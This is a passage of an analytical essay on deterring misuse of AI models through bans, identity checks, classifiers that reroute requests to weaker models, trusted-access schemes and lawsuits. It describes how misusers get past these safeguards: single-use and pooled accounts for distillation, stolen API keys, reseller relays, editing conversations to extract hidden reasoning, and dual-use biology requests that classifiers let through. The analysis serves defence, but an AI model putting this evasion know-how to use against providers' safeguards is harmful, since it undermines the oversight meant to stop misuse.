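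Some survey evidence supports this interaction. As Paternoster and Iovanni explain in *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, Harold Grasmick and George Bryjak found that, among people who thought they were likely to be punished, those who expected severe punishment reported fewer offences. But Grasmick and Bryjak compared people's current beliefs with crimes they had already committed, so people who had offended and got off lightly may have learned that the penalties were mild.

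### Penalties closer in size to a ban

A ban that costs $100 to undo is more like a fine than a prison sentence, so research on small fines is more relevant. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, Friesen (2009) had 139 University of Queensland students play for real money. In each of 30 rounds, they could pay to comply with a regulation, or save the money and risk an inspection and a fine. Friesen compared larger fines with more likely inspections, keeping the expected fine the same. For example, a 20% chance of losing $10 and a 40% chance of losing $5 both have an expected fine of $2. Larger fines deterred more violations than equivalent increases in the chance of inspection. Becker's theory predicts this result for people who dislike risk, and 83% of the students had made risk-averse choices in an earlier set of lotteries.

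In an earlier experiment by Block and Gerety on collusion between firms, students responded more to larger fines and prisoners to a higher chance of being caught. It is unclear which group AI misusers resemble. Friesen suggests that students may be the better guide to fraud and traffic violations, and many of the accounts in Anthropic's cybercrime sample belonged to people with little skill. But someone who makes a living from stolen credit cards may be more like the prisoners. The students also knew the exact odds of an inspection, whereas a misuser has to guess.

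Outside the laboratory, fines deter some minor offences. Friesen cites Shimshack and Ward, who found that past fines did more than inspections to make industrial plants comply with water-pollution rules. However, a fine also shows that inspectors follow through, so the plants may have been responding partly to certainty. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2004) found that drivers in Israel and San Francisco ran fewer red lights after the authorities raised the fine. Drivers with criminal records responded about as strongly as the others, a result to weigh against the experiment with prisoners.

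A penalty can also be so small that it backfires. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six introduced a fine of ten shekels, then about $3. Late collections roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the fine was dropped. The parents apparently came to see the fine as the price of extra childcare, and stopped feeling guilty about keeping the staff waiting.

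A spammer who can replace an account for $10 may likewise treat a ban as a business expense. But he probably felt no guilt to begin with, so there is little reason to expect him to send more spam under bans that are cheap to escape than under no bans at all. The milder lesson for providers is that a small, predictable penalty can become a price, which people will pay whenever the misuse is worth more.

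### The cost of finishing a project

A simple model shows how this price depends on detection and on the re-entry cost. Suppose that a user needs N answered queries. The provider catches and blocks each attempt with probability p and then bans the account, and the user spends R to get back in. He keeps trying until he has all N answers. On average he makes N/(1 − p) attempts, and the provider catches a fraction p of them. His expected cost is therefore

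N × p/(1 − p) × R

For a project that needs 100 answers, this gives:

| Chance of catching each attempt | Expected bans | R = $10 | R = $100 | R = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3 | $53 | $526 | $5,263 |
| 10% | 11.1 | $111 | $1,111 | $11,111 |
| 50% | 100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 90% | 900 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $900,000 |
| 99% | 9,900 | $99,000 | $990,000 | $9,900,000 |

With a 5% detection rate and $10 accounts, the user can expect about five bans and a total cost of $53 for replacement accounts. If the first ban were final, the same monitor would stop more than 99% of such projects. Doubling the detection rate raises the cost to $111, which is unlikely to deter anyone with a serious purpose. Raising the re-entry cost to $1,000, with detection still at 5%, raises the total to $5,263.

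Doubling R doubles the cost, and doubling p from 5% to 10% slightly more than doubles it, so the formula itself does not favour severity. The case for costlier bans is that a provider may be able to raise R by a larger factor than p. Catching twice as many harmful queries may mean accepting many more false alarms, while a single identity check might multiply the price of a replacement account several times. Whether it does depends on what stolen or borrowed identities cost.

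Near-perfect detection is also very expensive for the user. Moving from 90% to 99% detection multiplies his cost by eleven, because the share of attempts that succeed falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. This increase depends on the provider blocking the answer before the user reads it. If the ban comes a day after he reads each answer, every attempt succeeds, so he needs only N attempts and his expected cost is N × p × R. With a 99% detection rate, $10 accounts and N = 100, that is $990 instead of $99,000. At a 5% detection rate, the delay barely changes the cost ($50 instead of $53).

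The user will go ahead if the finished project is worth more to him than the expected cost. If it is worth $5,000, a provider that catches 5% of attempts needs a re-entry cost above $950 to deter him, and one that catches 10% needs a re-entry cost above $450. A fraudster who wants a single convincing letter is much harder to deter, because with 5% detection his expected cost is only about $53 even when a ban costs him $1,000. A terrorist may be willing to spend everything he has. A higher re-entry cost will stop him only if he can't pay it, so the provider has to rely on incapacitation.

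In practice, a provider often can't raise either certainty or severity without raising the other. Suppose a user spreads his queries over five accounts that cost $10 each. If the provider catches him on one account and closes only that one, he loses $10. If it uses account linking to identify and close all five, he loses $50. Linking also lets the provider review the five histories together, which Brown and colleagues' results suggest would make split-up requests easier to spot. If the detection rate rises from 5% to 10% as a result, his expected cost goes from $53 to $556.

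### Bans in a safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) measures the burden of a ban in time instead of dollars. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, a hypothetical developer wants to show that its model adds little to the risk of a large-scale harm. The misusers are novices with less than $30,000, and each attempt takes more than two weeks. The developer's safeguards include refusals, classifiers and an identity check that makes it hard to open a new account after a ban. The developer also reports users to the authorities in the worst cases.

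To test these safeguards, the developer pays a red team, people who try to get harmful answers out of the model. Banning them whenever they were caught would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results erratic. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore lets them keep their accounts, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds time to their score. A separate "ban evaluation" determines how much time to add. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks, and experts then adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't use, such as buying a stolen passport. The developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks.

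The added time then changes the developer's estimate of how likely a novice is to succeed:

P_post(r/Q + E(r)) = P_pre(r/Q)

Q is the number of dangerous requests a novice would make each day if the model had no safeguards, so r/Q is the number of days he would need for r requests. E(r) is the extra time he needs to get those requests past the safeguards, including time lost to bans. P_pre is his chance of success after a given time without the safeguards, and P_post is his chance with them. The safeguards therefore delay when he reaches any given chance of success by the time it takes to evade them.

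For example, suppose that a novice would make three requests a day and have a 10% chance of success after 60 requests, on day 20. If he needs ten days to find jailbreaks and four bans cost him five days each, he doesn't reach 10% until day 50. If the developer doubles the time it takes to recover from a ban, he reaches it on day 70. Some novices will have given up by then, and experts estimate how many. Multiplying the resulting average chance of success by the number of attempts and the damage from each success gives the total risk with the model available. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. (The published formula for this last quantity appears to contain a misprint. It uses the chance of success with an unguarded model, in which case releasing the model could never seem to add any risk.)

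Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Two of them probably understate the benefit of making bans harder to escape. The first is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, so fear of a ban never stops anyone from starting. The second is that the AI model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, so the money a user spends on new accounts and his fear of the police count only if the developer converts them into time.

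Clymer and colleagues also assume that the novice makes the same requests in the same order as he would without safeguards, and that he wants to make a fixed number each day. A real attacker could save up his questions and ask only the most useful ones, which would mean fewer bans. They acknowledge that such a safety case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

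A developer could use their method to compare making bans harder to escape with improving detection, though they do not argue that the former is a better investment. Better detection would increase the number of bans in E(r), while a stricter identity check would lengthen the delay from each one. The developer would only need to run the ban evaluation on its existing checks and again on a proposed replacement.

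### Checking identities

Identity verification is the most direct way to make it harder for banned users to return. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask a customer for an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and for a live selfie. Businesses must also give their legal name, address and registration number. The company does not ask everyone, but customers may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine checks.

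Anthropic can also demand identification when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide identification. The check also helps with detection, because Anthropic can request a passport when the evidence may be too weak to justify closing an account and the customer could well be innocent. An honest customer can usually comply, but a reseller with a thousand accounts would need a thousand people willing to show their faces.

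OpenAI has become stricter about how often a person can use the same document. When it announced verification for organisations using its API in April 2025, one document could verify one organisation every 90 days, Rimjhim Singh reported in *Business Standard*. Someone who lost an account could therefore have verified another within three months. OpenAI now limits each person to a single account or organisation, according to its *API Organization Verification*, and warns that attempts to verify more may lead to blocked access. If OpenAI also applies the limit after a ban, a banned customer will need somebody else's document to regain the same access.

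But a customer who fails OpenAI's organisation check keeps whatever access he already had. The check protects particular models and features, and a misuser who can manage without them never has to take it. OpenAI does sometimes ask ordinary users for identification, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* states that the company makes no exceptions. In general, an identity check makes it harder to return after a ban only if it covers every route back to equivalent access. If a banned user can return through an account that nobody has asked to verify, returning is only as hard as getting that account.

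### Enforcement against organisations

Some misusers are companies with thousands of accounts, and closing one account barely affects them. Much of the evidence concerns distillation, training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but their terms forbid competitors from doing so without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so losing one account would have barely reduced the data the campaigns collected.

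Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before it acts, so that it can act against all of them at once. This large-scale account linking should mean that a ban sets the organisation back in proportion to the number of accounts closed. But according to Anthropic, the Chinese technology company Alibaba lost nearly 5,000 accounts and carried on with a second pool. An organisation may not need its own accounts at all. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

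Providers can also make bans more severe by making new accounts less useful than old ones. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's hidden reasoning, because attackers had used such changes to get the model to reveal it. An attacker who loses an older account can buy a new one, but the new one will not do everything the old one did. Anthropic introduced the restriction to protect the reasoning, and its effect on bans is a side effect. Restricting new accounts is also easy for a provider, since it doesn't require checking anyone's identity.

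A large company can probably afford any re-entry cost that a provider acting alone could impose. In June 2026, Anthropic urged Congress to penalise campaigns like the one it accused Alibaba of running, according to KPRC AM 950's *U.S. AI Giant Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Extracting Claude Capabilities* (2026). Legal penalties could affect a company's finances and business, which a ban does not.

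### Taking misusers to court

Providers can sue under existing law. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a case against a group the company calls Storm-2139. Its members used customers' login details, found in public sources, to get into accounts with AI services, including one that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. They altered what the services would produce and resold access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. A ban would have been nearly useless against them because the accounts belonged to Microsoft's customers.

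Microsoft discovered the breach in July 2024, according to the security news site teiss. In December it sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. By the end of February 2025 it had named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing to refer the case to police in several countries.

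Members of the group reacted by speculating online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some published personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers and blamed one another. One email described a service with more than 3,500 users and listed people the writer held responsible. The lawsuit thus helped Microsoft find more offenders as well as punish those it already knew about.

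Microsoft sees this reaction as evidence of a powerful deterrent. The messages show that some members were frightened, but frightened people may move to a service whose owner is less likely to sue instead of stopping. teiss reports signs that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Microsoft has an interest in presenting the case as a success, and it gives no figures for misuse before and after the seizure.

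Lawsuits are the closest thing AI providers have to Becker's rare but heavy penalty. Microsoft took seven months to name defendants after discovering the breach, and no company could do the same for even a small fraction of the accounts it bans. Collecting damages from a defendant in Iran would also be difficult. But Microsoft published his name and a screenshot of his LinkedIn page, so he may suffer some of the informal consequences that Nagin thinks can be worse than an official punishment, whether or not he ever pays damages.

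## The case for blocking misuse instead of punishing it

Lawsuits and bans usually come after a model has given a harmful answer. A third view is that a provider should put any additional effort into blocking such answers, whether or not it catches the people who ask for them. In Durlauf and Nagin's simple model of crime, better detection raises p, the probability of punishment, and a harsher ban lowers U(caught), how well off the offender is if he is punished. Blocking lowers U(not caught), how well off he is if he gets away with it. A fraudster who gets nothing useful from a model has no reason to use it, even if he would never be banned.

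Some criminologists argue outright that ordinary crime should be blocked instead of punished. For AI misuse, this view is mostly inferred from what companies do, because the companies that block answers also ban users and don't propose to stop banning them.

### Making the crime harder

Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, defines situational crime prevention as measures against one highly specific kind of crime that change its immediate setting to make it harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable. The idea grew out of British government research in the 1960s and 1970s on young offenders in hostels and training schools. Whether a boy ran away or reoffended during his stay seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. Clarke argues that criminologists had spent too much time explaining criminals and too little explaining crimes,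 which need an opportunity as well as a willing offender. He gives the main role in prevention to the organisations whose products and services create these opportunities, such as phone companies and car parks, a description that also fits AI providers well.

Blocking misuse overlaps with catching more of it. Obscene phone calls in New Jersey seem to have fallen substantially after Caller ID was introduced, but Caller ID threatened the callers' anonymity, which is closer to raising the perceived certainty of being caught than to blocking. Baggage screening is a purer example of blocking. Clarke credits it with virtually eliminating aircraft hijackings, which few people commit on impulse.

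Some of the best measurements come from car theft. West Germany required steering-column locks, which stop a thief from steering a car without the key. The rule applied to new cars and most new motorcycles from July 1961, and to those already on the road a year later. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20% lower than in 1960. Researchers had earlier reported a 63% fall in car thefts because they unknowingly compared a figure that included motorcycles with one that didn't. In Britain, manufacturers fitted the locks only to new cars. The share of stolen vehicles that were new fell from 20.9% in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973, but total thefts rose because thieves turned to older cars.

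The locks seem to have done little for motorcycles. A thief can force the lock with the handlebars, or lift the front wheel and push the motorcycle away. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a study for the British Home Office, makes a related point about thefts from inside cars, where the evidence that security helped is weaker. Almost anyone who steals a car has to drive it away, so a manufacturer can concentrate on that step, whereas someone who wants a bag from the back seat has several ways in.

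Morgan and colleagues found stronger effects for electronic immobilisers, which prevent the engine from starting without the right key. They estimated when half the vehicles in each of seven countries had an immobiliser, and found that thefts fell by 34% to 46% over the next five years. In England and Wales, the share of vehicle crimes that police solved changed little as thefts rose and then fell, so the devices probably worked by making theft harder rather than by getting more thieves caught. But thefts there had started falling in 1993, when fewer than 5% of vehicles had immobilisers. Morgan and colleagues tentatively credit the devices with a quarter to a half of the decline.

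*The engine immobiliser* (2016) used the European Union's requirement for immobilisers in new cars to isolate their effect on theft. It estimated that they cut car theft by 40%, even after counting the additional thefts of cars without them. Preventing one theft required fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or about €1,700 in total.

An immobiliser works even on a car thief who has never thought about the police, and blocking works on misusers in the same way. Whether a classifier works as well as an immobiliser depends on the misuse. Someone who wants a model to find weaknesses in a particular program needs that specific answer, just as a car thief needs to start the engine, but a fraudster who wants a persuasive letter can ask for it in many harmless-looking ways.

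### Stopping the answer

Anthropic's Fable models show how real-time blocking works. Automated classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The block may come before the answer starts or partway through it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the system then usually passes the request to a weaker model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking techniques. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. When the system blocks an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning, no other model answers.

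Passing a request to a weaker model takes away only the extra help the stronger model could have given. A student with an innocent question still gets an answer, and a misuser gets no more help than he could have had by choosing the weaker model. Rerouting a request by mistake therefore does less harm than refusing it by mistake, so the provider can block more broadly.

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, after its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant help that he couldn't find elsewhere. The classifiers that block questions learn from examples based on written rules about what to allow. In August 2026 the company rewrote the rules and retrained the biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in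 the company's tests. Most questions about symptoms or laboratory results now get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so professional biologists can't yet rely on Fable.

The 85% figure is the reduction in how much the classifier blocks, so it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier misses. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. Dual-use research is hard to classify even with good rules. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

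### Sending suspicious traffic to a weaker model

OpenAI had used a similar method against hacking in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords. But OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a user who asks it to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to repair the program or break into it.

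The company therefore added automated monitors to look for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, an older model that was less capable at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, programmers saw a notice in the latest version of the Codex command-line tool and could check the API's request logs to see which model had replied. They could report a mistake, or regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. Businesses could request access for a whole team.

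OpenAI first applied these checks to accounts but planned to apply most of them to individual requests as the system grew. If one suspicious request moves a whole account to a weaker model, the user also gets worse answers to harmless questions, so the measure is partly a mild penalty. Checking each request separately withholds only the answer that looked dangerous. This is fairer to honest programmers, but it ignores the user's history, which Brown and colleagues found useful against split-up requests.

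OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. If so, few honest users would notice it, but that doesn't show how much hacking it prevented.

### Giving vetted users a key

An immobiliser only checks for the right key, but a classifier has to infer from the text whether the user means harm. The same question can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user could give a reason for asking, but he could also make it up.

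Wybitul proposes that a provider refuse such ambiguous requests by default and open each category of knowledge to people with suitable credentials. Questions about gene-editing methods might require an identity check, at a one-time cost of less than $2 per user, while the question about viral proteins might require a biosafety certificate. If the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users are no worse off. Restricting answers that are now freely available would inconvenience some honest users, but it would make it harder to assemble a dangerous answer from innocent-looking parts. Wybitul estimates that even a check on every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of requests. Nobody has tested the full proposal. Wybitul also acknowledges that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that honest researchers need.

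OpenAI and Anthropic now run trusted access schemes on similar lines. OpenAI's began as the identity check for GPT-5.3-Codex and now belongs to a set of security products called Daybreak. OpenAI offers two levels of access:

- Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair works. Individuals can apply.
- Daybreak Red is for more advanced work, including authorised security assessments, and includes specialised hacking models. Only approved organisations can normally get it, and one model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a separate approval.

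On the recent GPT-6.2 models, only Red reduces refusals, and some remain even with it. Approval has no effect until an administrator enables the access and someone turns it on for a request. Customers may not resell the access or build it into products for outsiders.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model at first to only a few organisations that secure critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, this was meant to give them time to repair weaknesses before attackers had models as capable. The company then released a single underlying model in two forms that differed only in their safeguards. It sold Fable 5 to the public with the safeguards in place, and offered Mythos 5, with some of them lifted, to the vetted group.

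Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has since grown from one level of access to three, and it covers the newer Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Applicants must identify themselves, describe their security work and confirm that they have the required security controls. Anthropic currently limits individuals to a level called Defense. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists more permissive safeguards for their work.

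The biology scheme is newer than the ones for hacking. In July 2026, *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, noted that nobody had systematically deployed this kind of user verification for AI biosecurity. It recommended refusing the most dangerous content to almost everyone and allowing verified scientists with institutional oversight to access other sensitive material. Access would still be restricted for the most dangerous pathogens, even for those scientists.

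### Research that the classifiers let through

In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for biological research that could help produce either medicines or weapons. The scientists had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from unsupported countries. Anthropic withheld their names and locations and did not claim that any of them intended harm.

In two of the cases, the classifiers stopped the work they were designed to stop. In one, they blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to change how well it spreads and evades the immune system. In the other, they kept a bird flu researcher away from the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave him mostly clerical help.

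The classifiers allowed most of the work in the other three cases. One user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The proposed experiments would have weakened a virus by removing a gene, which made the request look defensive, but knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is just as useful to someone who wants to strengthen it. Another researcher catalogued animal venoms and built software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants. Some of the molecules in the catalogue could have led to paralysing agents. The last researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in his progress reports.

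Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and to allow work like the venom and toxin projects, in which experts studied new compounds. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical fields, so it can't allow all the beneficial work while stopping all the harmful work. Anthropic judged that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes, with classifiers still restricting access to the most dangerous material.

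The cases are good evidence of what classifiers miss, but weaker evidence that vetting would do better. The users were working scientists, and several could describe their projects as medicine. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported countries, so it didn't have to decide whether the research was harmful. A trusted access scheme could also reject applicants because of their country or institution. It would find it harder to screen out someone at a respected laboratory in a supported country who had a harmful purpose, or who didn't know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

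Vetting also depends on reviewers staying careful, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human review can become perfunctory. The number of worrying cases may at least be manageable. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A small team could read that many closely, though it would also have to process applications from every honest biologist who wanted access.

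### Why blocking needs bans

When a user can keep trying, the arithmetic that helped the monitor in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's biology example helps him instead. If the classifier blocks each attempt with probability b, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − b^n

The table shows this for a provider that closes an account after three attempts.

| Chance of blocking each attempt | One account (3 attempts) | 10 accounts (30 attempts) | 100 accounts (300 attempts) |
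|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

If the provider improves its classifier from 99% to 99.9%, the chance of success for a user with ten accounts falls from 26% to 3%. Getting ten times as many accounts would bring it back to 26%. The 90 additional accounts would cost him $900 at $10 each, or $90,000 at $1,000 each, so cheap accounts can cancel out a large and probably expensive improvement in blocking. Without bans, he could make all 300 attempts from one account.

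Real attempts aren't independent. If a classifier reliably recognises a subject, a user gains little by asking about it 300 times. But if the classifier has a blind spot, the user only has to find it once, and they can then tell others. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case therefore pays outsiders to report weaknesses and retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on the ones it learns about. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of all the safeguards, and the risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, longer than the month the developer had allowed itself to respond. The simulation used illustrative numbers and assumed that a novice needs weeks to cause large-scale harm. Quicker misuse would leave less time for repairs, and in either case the developer has to detect the failure first.

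Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model answers, for blocked attempts to copy its models, and for some blocked requests about developing frontier AI. It says the aim is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model's price starts at $8 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At that price, one person who sent 300 blocked requests of 1,000 tokens each would pay only $2.40, while an operation that sent a million would pay $8,000.

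A block can also be the first sign of a larger problem. In the chikungunya case, the classifier had already stopped the request, but the combination of the subject and the military institute led Anthropic to investigate further. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, which a refusal alone would have left in place. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research.

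Trusted access makes detection and bans more important, because a provider that blocks fewer of a vetted user's requests has to rely more on monitoring and the threat of removing access. Anthropic therefore considers keeping records of use necessary for offering advanced biology safely. The threat should also deter vetted users more, because a security firm that lost its approval could leave its whole team without the tools until it regained the provider's trust.

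## How cheaply banned users return

A security firm that loses its vetted access has to regain the provider's trust, but someone who loses an ordinary account only has to get another one. The case for costlier bans depends on replacement accounts being cheap, and published cases and market prices suggest that they often are. In some of those cases, though, detection was useful even though the bans were not.

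### Accounts dropped after one conversation

OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation, got one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account before it could be banned and opened another. The finished malware was hidden in a fake copy of a popular tool for video gamers.

The ban was no penalty for this operator, who had already discarded the accounts. OpenAI still detected the cluster through its large-scale system for finding cyber abuse, banned all the accounts, and worked with the site that hosted the malware to take it down. OpenAI saw no evidence that the malware had spread widely, and it believes the operator's use of ChatGPT allowed the company to catch the operation early. Losing the download page probably hurt the operator more than losing the accounts. Detection can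 therefore be worth paying for even when accounts are free, provided that the company can use what it finds to do more than close accounts.

Other operators come back after a ban and are caught again. In October 2025, OpenAI reported the return of "Stop News", an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. By then the company had disrupted more than 40 networks in 20 months. That record can't show how many of them returned, because OpenAI would count a returning group it didn't recognise as new and would miss any group it didn't detect.

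### Pools of thousands of accounts

Companies that want a model's answers in bulk hold thousands of accounts. Anthropic calls Alibaba's distillation campaign the largest it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When the campaign's operators lost their first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, they had a second ready. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies were apparently using the same reseller networks.

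Moonshot used its accounts partly to serve its own customers, forwarding their questions to Claude and presenting the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. The table shows how thinly four companies spread their traffic.

| Company and period | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 850 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 55 |
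| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,800 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 270 |

Losing one account reduced Moonshot's capacity by about a five-thousandth. Even replacing a whole pool may be affordable. If a replacement account costs $10, Alibaba's operators could have replaced 5,000 of them for $50,000, or about 0.03 cents for each exchange they collected. At $1,000 per account, they would have paid $5 million, or about three cents per exchange.

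The cost rises much faster if the provider also finds each new pool of accounts quickly. If Anthropic had closed 5,000 accounts every week for those three months, replacing them would have cost about $650,000 at $10 each and $65 million at $1,000 each. A buyer on this scale will hardly notice a higher re-entry cost unless he has to pay it repeatedly.

Attackers who use a stolen key don't pay for an account. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates kept one company's key for roughly three weeks. According to Anthropic, in that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed a blockchain identity service, continued an attack on a nonprofit and worked on their own shop for stolen card details. Three weeks is a long time for a group that, in another break-in, went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

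The group was using a key stolen from a company, so closing the account would have punished the victim. The group may also have had other keys, because it had stolen AI keys in several of its break-ins. A passport check would not have helped either, because the account belonged to a genuine business. The provider could have limited the damage only by noticing sooner that someone else was using the key.

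### What a new account costs

The longest record of prices comes from social media and email. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed 27 sellers of Twitter accounts and, with Twitter's permission, bought 121,027 accounts over ten months. They typically paid $40 per thousand, or four cents each, according to an article in the magazine of the RCMP, Canada's national police force. During the months they were active, the sellers appeared to be responsible for 10% to 20% of all accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam.

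When the researchers reported their findings, Twitter suspended more than 95% of the suspect accounts, according to SC Magazine. If a buyer loses 95 accounts out of 100, each survivor costs him 20 times the list price, or 80 cents, which is still cheap. But because so few sellers supplied so much of the spam, a platform that learned to recognise their stock could close accounts before buyers used them.

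Platforms then began to demand a phone number. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), Thomas, Latskiv and colleagues bought 4,695 Google accounts that sellers had verified by phone. Prices ran from $85 to $500 per thousand, according to the slides of their talk, *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, while Yahoo accounts cost $8 and accounts at the Russian service Mail.ru cost $5. Google disabled 68% of the first batch within a month, so each account that lasted effectively cost about three times its purchase price.

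A decade later, passing a phone check costs no more. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* presents an index of what sellers charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. The study behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The table gives some average prices for the year to July 2025.

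| Verification for | Average price |
|---|---|
| Meta, Grindr or Shopify, worldwide | $0.08 |
| X or Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Any platform, Russian number | $0.08 |
| Any platform, British number | $0.10 |
| Any platform, US number | $0.26 |
| Any platform, Australian number | $3.24 |
| Any platform, Japanese number | $4.93 |

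Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). But the list price doesn't account for failed attempts. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, it succeeded 21% of the time with one big supplier and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer had to pay for every failure, each successful verification from the worse supplier would cost about $1.24 at a list price of 26 cents.

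Anthropic asks for a payment card from a supported country and a matching billing address as well as a phone number, according to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026). The Cambridge prices are therefore the minimum cost of replacing such an account. The $10 used in several of the earlier calculations is only a guess, though a plausible one.

### Access through a reseller

A banned user can return by buying access through someone else's account. The largest known market for such access serves China, where Anthropic does not sell its models. Qian found that its customers include professors, students, hobbyists and programmers, so most of them presumably just want to use a good model. Resellers usually charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic does. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who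 said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this trade.

Some resellers charge even less. Lenhard (2026) tracked 49 of them in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, a blog post for the security company Vectoral. The cheapest had a median discount of 97.8%, and the tenth cheapest 94.1%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $60.

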